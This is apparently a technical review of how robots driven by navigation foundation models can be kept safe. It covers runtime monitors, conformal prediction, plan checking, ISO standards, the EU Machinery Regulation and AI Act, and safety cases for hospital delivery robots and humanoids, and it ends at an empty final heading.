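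The monitor also has to remain correct when the model goes wrong. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that a Simplex diagram does not establish independence, and that a safety case has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. Many camera-only robots would fail on shared sensors, because the model and the monitor use the same camera. A second copy of the same network wouldn't help. *GURU* cites nuclear engineering, where identical copies share software faults and the established defence is to use different designs.

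Developers of wheeled robots usually choose stopping as the fallback. Mitsch and colleagues call the corresponding guarantee passive safety: if a collision happens, the robot was standing still. They warn that a robot can satisfy it by stopping somewhere that makes a collision unavoidable. Their stronger version, passive friendly safety, requires a stationary robot to leave other road users enough room to stop:

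distance > *V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + *τV*

where *V* is the other party's top speed, *b*ₒ its braking rate and *τ* its reaction time.

A bus travelling at 40 kilometres per hour needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction. But braking that hard can throw standing passengers to the floor, which is how people were hurt in Tallinn. At a gentler 1.5 metres per second squared, the bus needs about 52 metres. A robot that halts on a crossing with the bus 30 metres away therefore passes the test if the bus brakes hard but fails it if the bus brakes gently. A better fallback may be to stop before the kerb but keep going once the robot is most of the way across. That fallback is no longer simple, because it must track the robot's position and the traffic.

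A balancing robot has a different difficulty. In the standard simplified model, which treats the body as an upside-down pendulum, a walking robot can come to rest in one step by placing its foot

*v*√(*z*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *z* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a humanoid with *z* = 0.9 metres that walks at 1 metre per second, this is about 30 centimetres. If a child is sitting on that spot, the robot has to find another way to avoid falling. Parma and colleagues can reasonably call a complete halt the safest response for an arm bolted to the ceiling, but for a humanoid, standing still is a skill that needs verification of its own.

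Repeated stops can also leave a robot unable to finish its job. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime filters check for local dangers such as collisions but do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission within its remaining budget. A hospital robot that keeps stopping safely could run out of battery and block a fire door.

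Few foundation models currently operate under a scheme this strict. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that such systems increasingly have layers of safety checks but typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formal rules for switching.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which SAFE uses to set its alarm threshold, guarantees an error rate instead of ruling errors out. It can be applied to any model, however badly calibrated. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, adapted it to agents that follow route instructions by choosing among fixed viewpoints. Instead of one move, the software outputs a set of plausible moves at each step, with the guarantee

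P(the correct move is in the set at every step of the route) ≥ 1 − *α*

where the user chooses the error rate *α*. If the set contains one move, the robot can take it. If it contains many, the robot can ask for help.

To calibrate the method, the team runs the model on *n* routes with known correct moves and records, for each route, the score from the step where the model rated the correct move worst. With 99 routes and *α* = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. A new route's worst-step score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

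Statisticians call the "equally likely" premise exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration routes and the new route leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. This holds if all the routes are random draws from the same source, but not if the robot is calibrated in offices with wide corridors and then used in a cluttered flat, where its scores are likely to be worse. The new route will then exceed the threshold more often than *α* allows, and nothing in the formula will show this.

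When Feliren and colleagues randomly split routes from the same pool into calibration and test sets, the average coverage of whole routes was within 0.0017 of the target in every condition. When they calibrated in buildings from the models' training data and tested in new ones, this coverage fell short of the target in five of six conditions. The average share of individual steps covered still met its target, but a single bad step can get a robot lost.

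Even without such a shift, the guarantee is an average over buildings. A 90% guarantee can hold even if coverage is perfect in nine buildings and zero in the tenth. Calibrating in the building where the robot will work helps until the layout changes, for example when furniture is moved. But reaching the low error rates that safety requires would take too many calibration routes to be economical. With fewer than 1/*α* − 1 routes, where *α* is the error rate, the method has to include every possible move in the set, so an error rate of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 routes.

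Large sets of candidate moves also limit how often the robot can act alone. With a 90% guarantee, the sets for one model, DUET, averaged 6.7 moves. Under a looser rule for requesting help, DUET's success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.9% at a request rate of 6.4%, and to 91.1% at a request rate of 32.3%. The help came from a simulator that always gave the right answer, and each intervention changed the later steps in ways the guarantee doesn't cover.

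*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a physical robot that searches for objects in flats. A general vision-language model scores possible directions, and the software discards those below a calibrated threshold. Under the paper's theorem, the robot will find the object with probability at least 1 − *α*, assuming that a successful route exists among the candidate moves, that the robot carries out its moves reliably, and that it has time to go back and try every remaining option. The team chose *α* = 0.45 for the physical tests, so the guaranteed probability of success is only 55%. The robot succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 without calibration, a difference that could be due to chance. The 500 calibration runs were all simulated, so the guarantee also relies on real flats being exchangeable with simulated ones, as the team acknowledges.

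Neither guarantee covers physical contact, so the correct move may still lead through a doorway where a child is standing. Other researchers apply conformal prediction to people's movements. They draw a region around each predicted position and keep the robot out of it. But *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new robot plan changes how people move, which breaks guarantees calibrated on their earlier behaviour.

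*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its method enlarges the regions to allow for any distribution shift up to a stated size, and uses an observable quantity such as traffic density to generate suitable calibration data. In a crowd simulator, the method met its safety target under several kinds of shift. However, someone still has to specify how large the shift could be. That may be feasible for traffic density, but no one knows how to measure in advance how different an unfamiliar house will be.

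### Rules checked against a plan

Some dangers depend more on where a robot goes than on how close it comes to things. Temporal logic expresses rules about sequences of events, such as "always stay out of the construction area", in a form that software can check.

A check can miss a violation if the plan leaves out part of the route. For example, the command "go to the laboratory" doesn't mention the construction area, even if the only way to the laboratory is through it. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by expanding each command into the routes that the navigation software might take on a map of connected regions. It then searches every combination of location, progress through the plan and status of the rule. If no permitted route breaks the rule, GARV issues a certificate; otherwise, it returns a route that does.

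In 28 designed cases, GARV found all 12 hidden hazards and judged the 16 controls correctly. The team also examined 14 plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, that had already been through an existing checker called RoboGuard. RoboGuard had passed two plans whose routes went through the forbidden area. It gave no verdict on another five because the two programs used different formats for the "inspect" command. Such a mundane fault could easily disable a safety check in a real product.

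The certificate holds only if the list of routes includes everything the robot might do. Das and colleagues warn that an outdated map, a missing connection or a different choice of route can invalidate it, and they did not test perception errors or physical robots. This condition is hard to meet for an end-to-end navigation model. Even Robostral Navigate ended more than 3 metres from the goal in nearly a quarter of its benchmark runs, so a complete list of its possible routes would have to include routes to places it was not told to go. The check suits systems in which a conventional planner chooses the route and can keep the robot on it.

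Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, propose an architecture that would check rules against what the camera shows. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which handles continuous quantities and deadlines. One rule requires the robot to stay at least a metre from obstacles at all times, and another requires a drone to leave the airspace over a pavement within five seconds of entering it. For the first rule, the margin is the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle minus one metre, so a run whose closest approach is 1.3 metres has a margin of 30 centimetres. The planner would discard paths with negative margins before the robot sets off, and a monitor would keep checking the rules on the way.

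A vision-language model supplies the map. For each image point, the software multiplies the probability of each label by that label's cost and adds up the results:

*C* = Σₖ *S*ₖ*c*ₖ

where *S*ₖ is the probability of label *k* and *c*ₖ its cost. If an obstacle costs 100 and open floor costs 1, a glass door that the model rates as 97% floor and 3% obstacle has a cost of about 4. To the planner, it is slightly unattractive floor. The distance rule may not catch the mistake, because the distance to the nearest obstacle depends on the same camera. Sakano and colleagues also assume that someone has translated the written rules into logic correctly. The architecture is still theoretical, and the team has yet to build it.

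### Errors that survive a correct proof

Suppose a team meets every premise about timing, braking and motion, and proves that its robot never hits an obstacle that its sensors detect. The robot's collision risk then depends on what the sensors miss. If they miss one person in a thousand and the robot meets twenty people a day, it will fail to detect someone about every 50 days. Most of those people will step aside, but a toddler or a patient asleep on the floor won't. Mitsch and colleagues can turn their proofs into monitors that check whether the robot behaves as the model predicts while it runs. Such a monitor could detect weak brakes, but not a person the sensors miss.

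The team may also have proved the wrong property. A rule against touching anything would not have protected the passengers on the Tallinn bus. A rule against entering a crossing on red would have been better, but the robot misread the light, so a monitor using the same reading would have detected no violation. Choosing the rule and determining whether the light is red are separate problems, and the proof assumes that both have been solved.

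Proofs are still useful because they narrow down what a team needs to test. The team can measure the longest reaction time, the braking rate on a wet floor and how often the detector misses a person lying down, instead of waiting for 30,000 runs without an injury. It still has to study the building and the people who use it to find out which hazards to consider.

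## What safety standards and law require

Machine builders have long had a procedure for finding hazards and deciding how reliable each protective measure must be. It is based on functional safety, the engineering discipline of showing that safety functions work with a stated reliability. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. On a mobile robot, the most important safety function is usually the protective stop, which halts the robot when someone gets too close.

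The procedure works well for switches, laser scanners and brakes, but engineers have no settled way to apply it to a large neural network. A company that wants to sell a robot steered by a navigation foundation model therefore has a strong reason to rely on a different component to protect people.

### From a hazard to a performance level

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets out the usual steps for assessing and reducing risk. The manufacturer defines the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, and identifies the hazards. It then estimates how severe and how likely each injury is, and decides whether to reduce the risk. Design changes come first, protective measures second and warnings last. For a robot that carries meals around a hospital, the maker would first make the body lighter and lower the top speed, then add a protective stop, and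 could not use a warning sign in place of either step.

ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sets how reliable each safety function must be. Engineers ask whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. A heavy hospital robot could injure someone seriously and has people around it all day, so its protective stop needs level d if those people can usually step aside, or level e if they are patients who can't get out of the way.

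Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, meaning failures that would stop the safety function from working when needed. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to that limit.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures must stay below | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| b | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
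| c | 3 per million hours | 1 million |
| d | 1 per million hours | 3 million |
| e | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million |

One robot working eight hours a day would need more than 1,000 years to collect the three million hours for level d. A fleet of 1,000 would need about a year. The team would also have to trigger the stop repeatedly, because in ordinary driving a broken stop can go unnoticed until someone steps in front of the robot.

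Engineers instead calculate the rate from failure data for the components. Suppose a stop has two channels, either of which can halt the robot, and the robot tests both at regular intervals. The rate at which both are out of action is roughly

rate ≈ *λ*²*T* + *βλ*

where *λ* is the dangerous failure rate of each channel, *T* is the time between tests and *β* is the share of failures that disable both channels at once. If each channel fails once per 100,000 hours, the tests are daily and *β* is 2%, the first term comes to 0.0024 failures per million hours and the second to 0.2. The stop easily meets the limit for level d, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. If every failure disabled both channels, the rate would be 10 per million hours, ten times the limit. A second channel that depends on the same camera as the first is therefore worth much less than it appears.

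### Mistakes by parts that work

These rates cover only hardware failures. A neural network can fail to recognise a child in dim light while the camera, processor and brakes all work perfectly, so the calculation does not include that mistake.

In the earlier example, the robot's sensors miss someone about once every 50 days. If the robot works eight hours a day, that is about one miss per 400 hours, or 2,500 times the failure rate that performance level d allows. Even if most of those people step aside, a maker who quoted only the performance level of the stop function would leave out most of the risk.

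ISO 13849 also addresses faults in software, mainly through rules for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing it. These rules suit a short program in which a reviewer can find the lines that trigger a stop, but a model with eight billion parameters has no such lines. The standard's hardware calculation also treats failures as random, whereas a model can make the same mistake every evening when the light fades.

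### Which standard covers which robot

ISO, the international standards organisation, divides ground robots mainly by where they work and how they move. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, ISO 3691-4 driverless industrial trucks and ISO 13482 service robots. A draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that have to balance.

| Standard | Status | Detecting people and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | A robot that shares its workspace keeps a protective distance from people or limits the force of contact |
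| ISO 3691-4 | In force, 2023 edition | The truck detects people in its path and stops before a rigid part hits them |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in force; revision at final-draft stage in June 2026 | The revision covers object sensing, floor sensing, speed control, braking and stopping |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Requirements still under discussion |

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made its functional safety requirements explicit and absorbed a separate document on robots that work beside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It also added cybersecurity requirements. However, BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, so when an arm is mounted on a wheeled base, the standard covers the arm but not the base's movement.

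ISO 3691-4 covers driving for machines such as automated forklifts. Its tests use one cylinder to represent a standing person's leg and another to represent a person lying on the floor. The tests suit a laser scanner, which responds to most solid surfaces at the right height, but a neural network could detect both cylinders every time and still miss a child under a blanket.

ISO 13482 is the closest standard for the robots that navigation models are meant to steer in homes, shops and public buildings. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still awaiting approval in June 2026, although ISO had registered the final text in July 2025. The 2024 draft has separate clauses on navigation and on autonomous decisions, and an annex sets the required performance of each safety function. The draft defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, which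 lets the manufacturer distinguish a light brush from a dangerous blow, a distinction that Habitat's contact flag cannot make.

The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour, flying robots and medical devices. It also sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so although it may cover pavement delivery robots, it does little to address the hazard behind the Tallinn accident, in which a robot entered a crossing on red.

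Safety standards for humanoids have a similar gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. But it covers only workplaces where employers exclude the public or restrict its access. It refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482, whose 2024 draft includes a short clause on stability control.

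Two more general ISO standards are still working drafts. One covers other industrial mobile robots. The other, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, from April 2026, is meant to collect requirements common to service and industrial robots.

### The European Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are usually voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, is binding. Before selling a robot in the EU, the manufacturer must show that the robot meets the Regulation's health and safety requirements. A robot that follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

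The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can assess most products themselves but need an outside body for six high-risk categories. Two of these concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system.

Both categories apply only to systems that ensure safety functions. A navigation model that chooses the route but that nobody relies on to protect people falls into neither, regardless of its size. The robot it steers must still meet general requirements. Neither errors in the control logic nor the loss of a network connection may lead to hazardous situations. NavFoM ran on a remote server in its developers' tests, so a commercial version would need a way to remain safe when the connection drops.

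For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". This requirement restricts the main attraction of a navigation foundation model, which is that it can guide a robot almost anywhere. A maker could meet it by limiting the robot to, for example, the ground floor of one hospital and enforcing that limit outside the model, so that the robot would not go upstairs even if a visitor asked it to.

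Such machines must also be able to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it available for a year. This data would help an investigator find out whether a robot had detected a person before hitting them. But the Regulation reserves the data for national authorities checking compliance, so it gives an injured pedestrian no right of access.

Later changes to a machine can create new duties. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned physical or digital change that adds a hazard or increases a risk and requires new protective measures. If a hospital retrained a robot's model so the robot could carry heavier loads, and the robot then needed a different protective stop, the change could qualify. Baker McKenzie notes that people who modify machines will have to assess the risk. Because foundation models are easy to adapt, a customer could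 take on duties it did not expect.

Some home robots may fall outside the Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi could meet that condition, so its exclusion may depend on whether authorities regard a general-purpose home robot as a household appliance.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

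Developers usually fix a network's weights before they sell it. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a learned person detector with fixed weights needs outside assessment.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the requirements cover any behaviour that came from machine learning, even if the learning stops before the sale. Its examples include pretrained networks, reinforcement-learning policies with frozen weights and systems adapted from foundation models. Intertek would gain assessment business from this interpretation, but its argument has some force because a frozen network can still react unpredictably to an unfamiliar scene.

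The Regulation's wording suggests the opposite, because two of its provisions describe machines that change over time, unlike a frozen network. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The rules on control systems also mention changes that a machine makes to its own settings during a "learning phase".

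The Regulation's criteria for compulsory outside assessment give more support to Intertek's reading. They include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both problems affect frozen networks. The broader reading seems to fit the Regulation's purpose better, although the narrower one seems closer to its text. Manufacturers would be wise to plan for the broader reading, because finding out late that they need an outside assessment could be expensive.

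Official guidance on AI safety functions is unfinished. The Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of a guide to the Machinery Regulation on 5 November 2026, but none covers these functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status report from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. About ten weeks before the Regulation applies, the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were also incomplete. The finished guide will not be legally binding, as the Commission confirmed in the draft minutes of an April meeting (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026).

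The dispute matters less for some products. The Regulation separately restricts self-assessment for devices that detect people and for logic units that ensure safety functions. According to the European Commission, manufacturers of these products must either fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements or use an outside body. Participants at the same meeting were concerned that existing standards cover AI only partly. A company that sells a camera-based person detector as a separate safety component may therefore need outside assessment even if its frozen network is not "self-evolving". The dispute matters most to a robot maker that builds such a detector into its own machine.

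### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, on top of those in the Machinery Regulation. Perlo, Robey and colleagues criticised the overlap between the two laws as confusing in *Embodied AI* (2025). Since 27 July 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

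From January 2027, robot makers must meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements and its existing rules on self-evolving behaviour, but the more detailed AI requirements may come up to 18 months later. Until the EU recognises AI standards specific to machinery, makers can show compliance using the AI standards it recognises under the AI Act.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety standards, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions that the change's effect depends on what the Commission writes. That text must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. If it does so thoroughly, authorities could start to receive the incident reports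 that pavement fleets seldom publish, at least for robots with high-risk AI.

The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of a "safety component" in the AI Act. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software meant solely for automation or convenience. But the definition still includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, so a navigation model that can drive a heavy robot into a patient might well qualify, even if its only job is to follow directions. A maker would have a better case for excluding the model if an independent stop prevented its mistakes from causing injury.

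### Rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. State laws permit pavement robots as "personal delivery devices", usually with limits on weight and speed and a duty to yield to pedestrians. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017. Pennsylvania allows robots that weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) without cargo to travel at 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. At that speed, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a 0.1-second reaction needs nearly 8 metres to stop. Limits on speed and weight reduce harm whatever software is steering, but they do not measure how often a robot fails to detect someone.

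Makers of service robots can seek certification to UL 3300, a standard for consumer and commercial robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. State law does not generally require it, though a buyer or insurer may. Much of the remaining pressure on makers comes from lawsuits after an injury, such as the Arizona claim against Starship. Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules. Testing before deployment would be especially valuable for robots on pavements, because pedestrians cannot choose which robots they encounter.

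### A separate stop that engineers can certify

Standards bodies are working on ways to use AI in functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers both the use of AI inside a safety function and the use of safety functions without AI to protect people from an AI-controlled machine. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for these uses. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part of TS 22440 from the German standards body DIN, lists the same two options. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

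For a wheeled robot, a safety function without AI is the easier option today. If a safety-rated laser scanner detects anything in a protective zone around the robot, a safety controller applies the brakes, regardless of the navigation model's commands. As with runtime assurance, an assessor does not have to predict how the model will behave.

The zone has to cover the robot's stopping distance plus the distance a person can travel while it stops. The robot in the earlier example needs 0.6 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop. ISO 13855, a standard on placing safety devices, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. A person at that speed would cover about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the zone has to extend about 2.4 metres. For a child running at 3 metres per second, it would have to extend 3.9 metres. Under the 2024 ISO draft, makers are to check whether standard speeds like these suit elderly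 people and children.

This arrangement also lets a company replace the navigation model without repeating the whole assessment of the stop, provided the new model does not change the robot's speed, load or braking. The company still has to check whether the update creates other hazards. Learned guards such as CARE remain useful because they can steer around obstacles early, so the certified stop acts less often.

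However, the separate stop brings back the range sensor that camera-only designs leave out. Many scanners also cover only one horizontal plane, so they can miss an overhanging tabletop or the top of a staircase. The maker needs other safeguards for those hazards.

The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors after a stop. It allows the power to stay on where operation requires it, but the control system must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition. Humanoids need this exception because their stopped condition includes keeping their balance.

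Some protective decisions also depend on understanding a scene. If a maker relies on a delivery robot to wait at red lights so that it doesn't endanger traffic, reading the light is a safety function, and a laser scanner cannot perform it. The maker could certify a camera system to read the light, have a person confirm each crossing, or keep the robot away from roads with traffic lights.

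## The safety argument for a robot steered by a foundation model

A hospital that buys a robot needs more than a certificate for its protective stop, because a robot can also hurt people without running into them. The manufacturer has to address both collisions and these other hazards in a single argument, called the safety case. Making that argument is feasible today for a slow wheeled robot in a building the manufacturer knows well, but much harder for a humanoid or for a robot meant to follow any instruction anywhere.

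### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to test. An example is that one model of robot, with one software version, carrying up to 40 kilograms at up to 1 metre per second on the ground floor of one hospital, injures people less often than the trolleys it replaces. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest basing risk criteria on comparison with an existing system, as in this example, on existing standards, or on the views of people who know the setting.

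The safety claim applies only within an operating domain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad because they leave out payload, supervision and how close people come to the robot.

The team then looks for hazards, preferably with people who know the work. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mapped each step of a breast X-ray with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives. They combined two hazard analysis methods, using SHARD to examine what happens if a signal is missing, late or wrong, and STPA to find commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation. The resulting requirements rely less on a person reacting at the right moment.

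Each hazard gets a sub-claim, such as "the robot will not drive down the stairs", and each sub-claim needs evidence. The case should also state any remaining doubts. The hospital needs to know, for example, if every braking test took place on a dry floor.

For test runs, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes the safe-success rate:

safe-success rate = runs that completed the task without an unacceptable violation / all runs

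If any contact is unacceptable, the relevant measure is the share of VLN-SAFE episodes that succeeded without contact. The other episodes also need to be sorted into safe failures, unsafe failures and unsafe successes.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should contain, including long lists of topics the team has to consider. UL wrote the lists in its *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) mainly for light road vehicles, so a hospital robot's maker would have to add its own topics. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient".

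The standard extends the safety case to anything the robot's safety depends on, which in a hospital could include lifts, automatic doors and the wireless network. It does not cover how well people supervise the driving, so a company whose remote staff take over at difficult points would need a separate argument that they do this safely.

AMLAS, from the University of York, covers only the machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a car that has to detect pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The engineers turn this into a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians. The process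 requires 34 pieces of documentation for a single detector that performs one task.

A navigation foundation model fits this template poorly because a robot can take many acceptable paths down a hallway, whereas a pedestrian in an image has only one correct bounding box. AMLAS also expects the team to specify and justify the training data, which a company that downloads pretrained weights usually can't do. However, Hawkins and colleagues note that a component without machine learning can take over some of the responsibility for safety, and an argument for a hospital robot can start with such a component.

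### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Take a wheeled robot that carries medicine and samples along the corridors of one floor. It weighs 100 kilograms when loaded, drives at up to 1 metre per second and follows a camera-only navigation model. A safety-rated laser scanner monitors a zone that extends 2.4 metres ahead, enough for the robot to stop for someone walking towards it. The claim that the robot will not run into people hard enough to injure them then rests on four sub-claims:

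1. The scanner detects anyone standing or walking in the zone.
2. The robot stops within 0.6 metres, fully loaded, on the wettest floor the hospital allows.
3. The navigation model cannot switch off the stop, exceed the speed limit or drive in a direction that no scanner covers.
4. The stop meets the required performance level.

The evidence consists of component failure data, detection and braking tests, and an inspection of the wiring and safety software. To test the third sub-claim, engineers can replace the model with a program that keeps commanding full speed towards the nearest wall. The argument is strong for any navigation model and relies on methods that assessors already use for driverless trucks.

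It has a weak spot at doorways. Suppose a nurse steps out half a metre in front of the robot. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 10 centimetres before it brakes and 40 while braking at 1 metre per second squared. Its speed at impact is

√(1² − 2 × 1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45 metres per second

The impact energy falls from 50 joules to 10, but that could still knock over a frail patient. The team can't assume that the robot will keep to the middle of the corridor, because the model controls its path. The team could instead cap the speed at 0.5 metres per second, at which the robot stops within 18 centimetres, and fit a soft bumper for anyone who steps out closer than that. With these additions, the claim about harmful impacts is well supported whatever the model does.

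### Hazards the laser stop leaves

A horizontal laser beam hits nothing at the top of a staircase, so the way ahead seems clear. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) describes software that looks for such drops with LiDAR. The software could take seconds to mark a drop as dangerous, which left the robot at significant risk of driving over the edge. The hospital team needs to know how often a floor sensor misses a stair edge when the robot is moving at full speed, or to show that a closed door always blocks the stairs. The studies of navigation models don't measure this miss rate. Habitat's simulated robots can't fall, and VLN-PE removed every route with stairs.

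*Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) shows that glass can also look like free space to a LiDAR mapping system. Its method detects glass from the strength of the few reflections that return, then extends the obstacle from those points. *TOPGN* (2024), a related method, reports better navigation around transparent obstacles but may miss anything closer than 1.5 metres. It also needs several readings to map the glass and can fail on curved or tilted panes. These studies show that detection is possible, but the safety case needs a miss rate for the doors in this hospital. It would be simpler to put an opaque strip on each door at scanner height and test every door.

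The scanner also misses objects below its beam or overhanging it. In a simulation in *Parse Geometry from a Line* (2016), a scanner at a height of 20 centimetres missed chair seats, and one at 80 centimetres missed low bins as well. Downward-facing depth cameras can help. *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) reports detecting objects as small as 2 centimetres within 1.3 metres, more than twice the hospital robot's stopping distance. This evidence is useful but partial, because a full safety case would also need data on how often the cameras miss a hand, or a drip line on a shiny floor.

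The stop can make blocked exits worse, because a robot that halts for a crowd at a fire door stays there as long as the crowd does. The team would need to run fire drills that time how long the robot obstructs a door or a bed, and to test whether staff can release the brakes and push it away. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that staff may have to rescue a robot that travels independently. The safety case should also include how long a rescue takes at night. No published trial of a navigation foundation model appears to provide these times.

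Someone can also trip over a robot that has stopped correctly, especially a low one just around a corner. Lights and a taller body should help. To check, the team would have to observe a pilot deployment and count stumbles and near-stumbles per hour of operation. Published trials of navigation models don't seem to have included such a count.

Wrong destinations are better documented. In the Montréal trials, some models signalled arrival many metres from the goal. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day and goes to the wrong place on 1% of them would make one misdelivery every two days on average. The published rates come from other buildings and a different kind of task, so they can't establish this robot's rate. A drawer that opens only for the right recipient's badge would turn most misdeliveries into delays. The team would then need evidence that the lock works reliably and evidence of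 how long each medicine or blood sample can wait.

### Humanoids have no simple safe state

The hospital robot's brakes can hold it still even if every onboard computer fails, but a walking humanoid falls when it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). In their feasibility study at Siemens, they propose building everything outside the robot from certifiable parts, so that they can identify exactly what remains uncertified.

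A Unitree G1 carried a small cube between two workstations in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. If someone crosses a light curtain on the open side or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. Software on the robot then uses the robot's own walking policy to bring it to a balanced standstill.

The study compares this chain with a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, in which two monitored switches cut the power. That design has a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, while the strictest performance level allows 100. The humanoid cell instead relies on the walking policy to stop the robot. Nobody has established that policy's failure rate, and the onboard computer isn't safety-rated. Ding and colleagues sensibly don't claim a performance level for the whole system.

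If a stop command arrives while a humanoid has one foot in the air, the robot has to finish the step, because an abrupt halt could topple it. The team measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and gives a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds from the moment someone crosses the curtain. That total seems to use the measured radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, although the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it forces a stop. Using the larger figure raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. At the standard walking speed, this adds about 25 centimetres to the required distance between the curtain and the robot, bringing it to roughly 2 metres before the standard's other allowances.

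The team also cut communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but the true fall rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Ding and colleagues left reliability and a full set of stopping distances for later work.

A hospital corridor has no fixed boundary on which to mount a light curtain, so a humanoid there would need certified sensing on its body. It would also need a certified way to stay upright, and its maker could not yet reuse the safety argument for wheeled robots.

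### Little published evidence to put in the case

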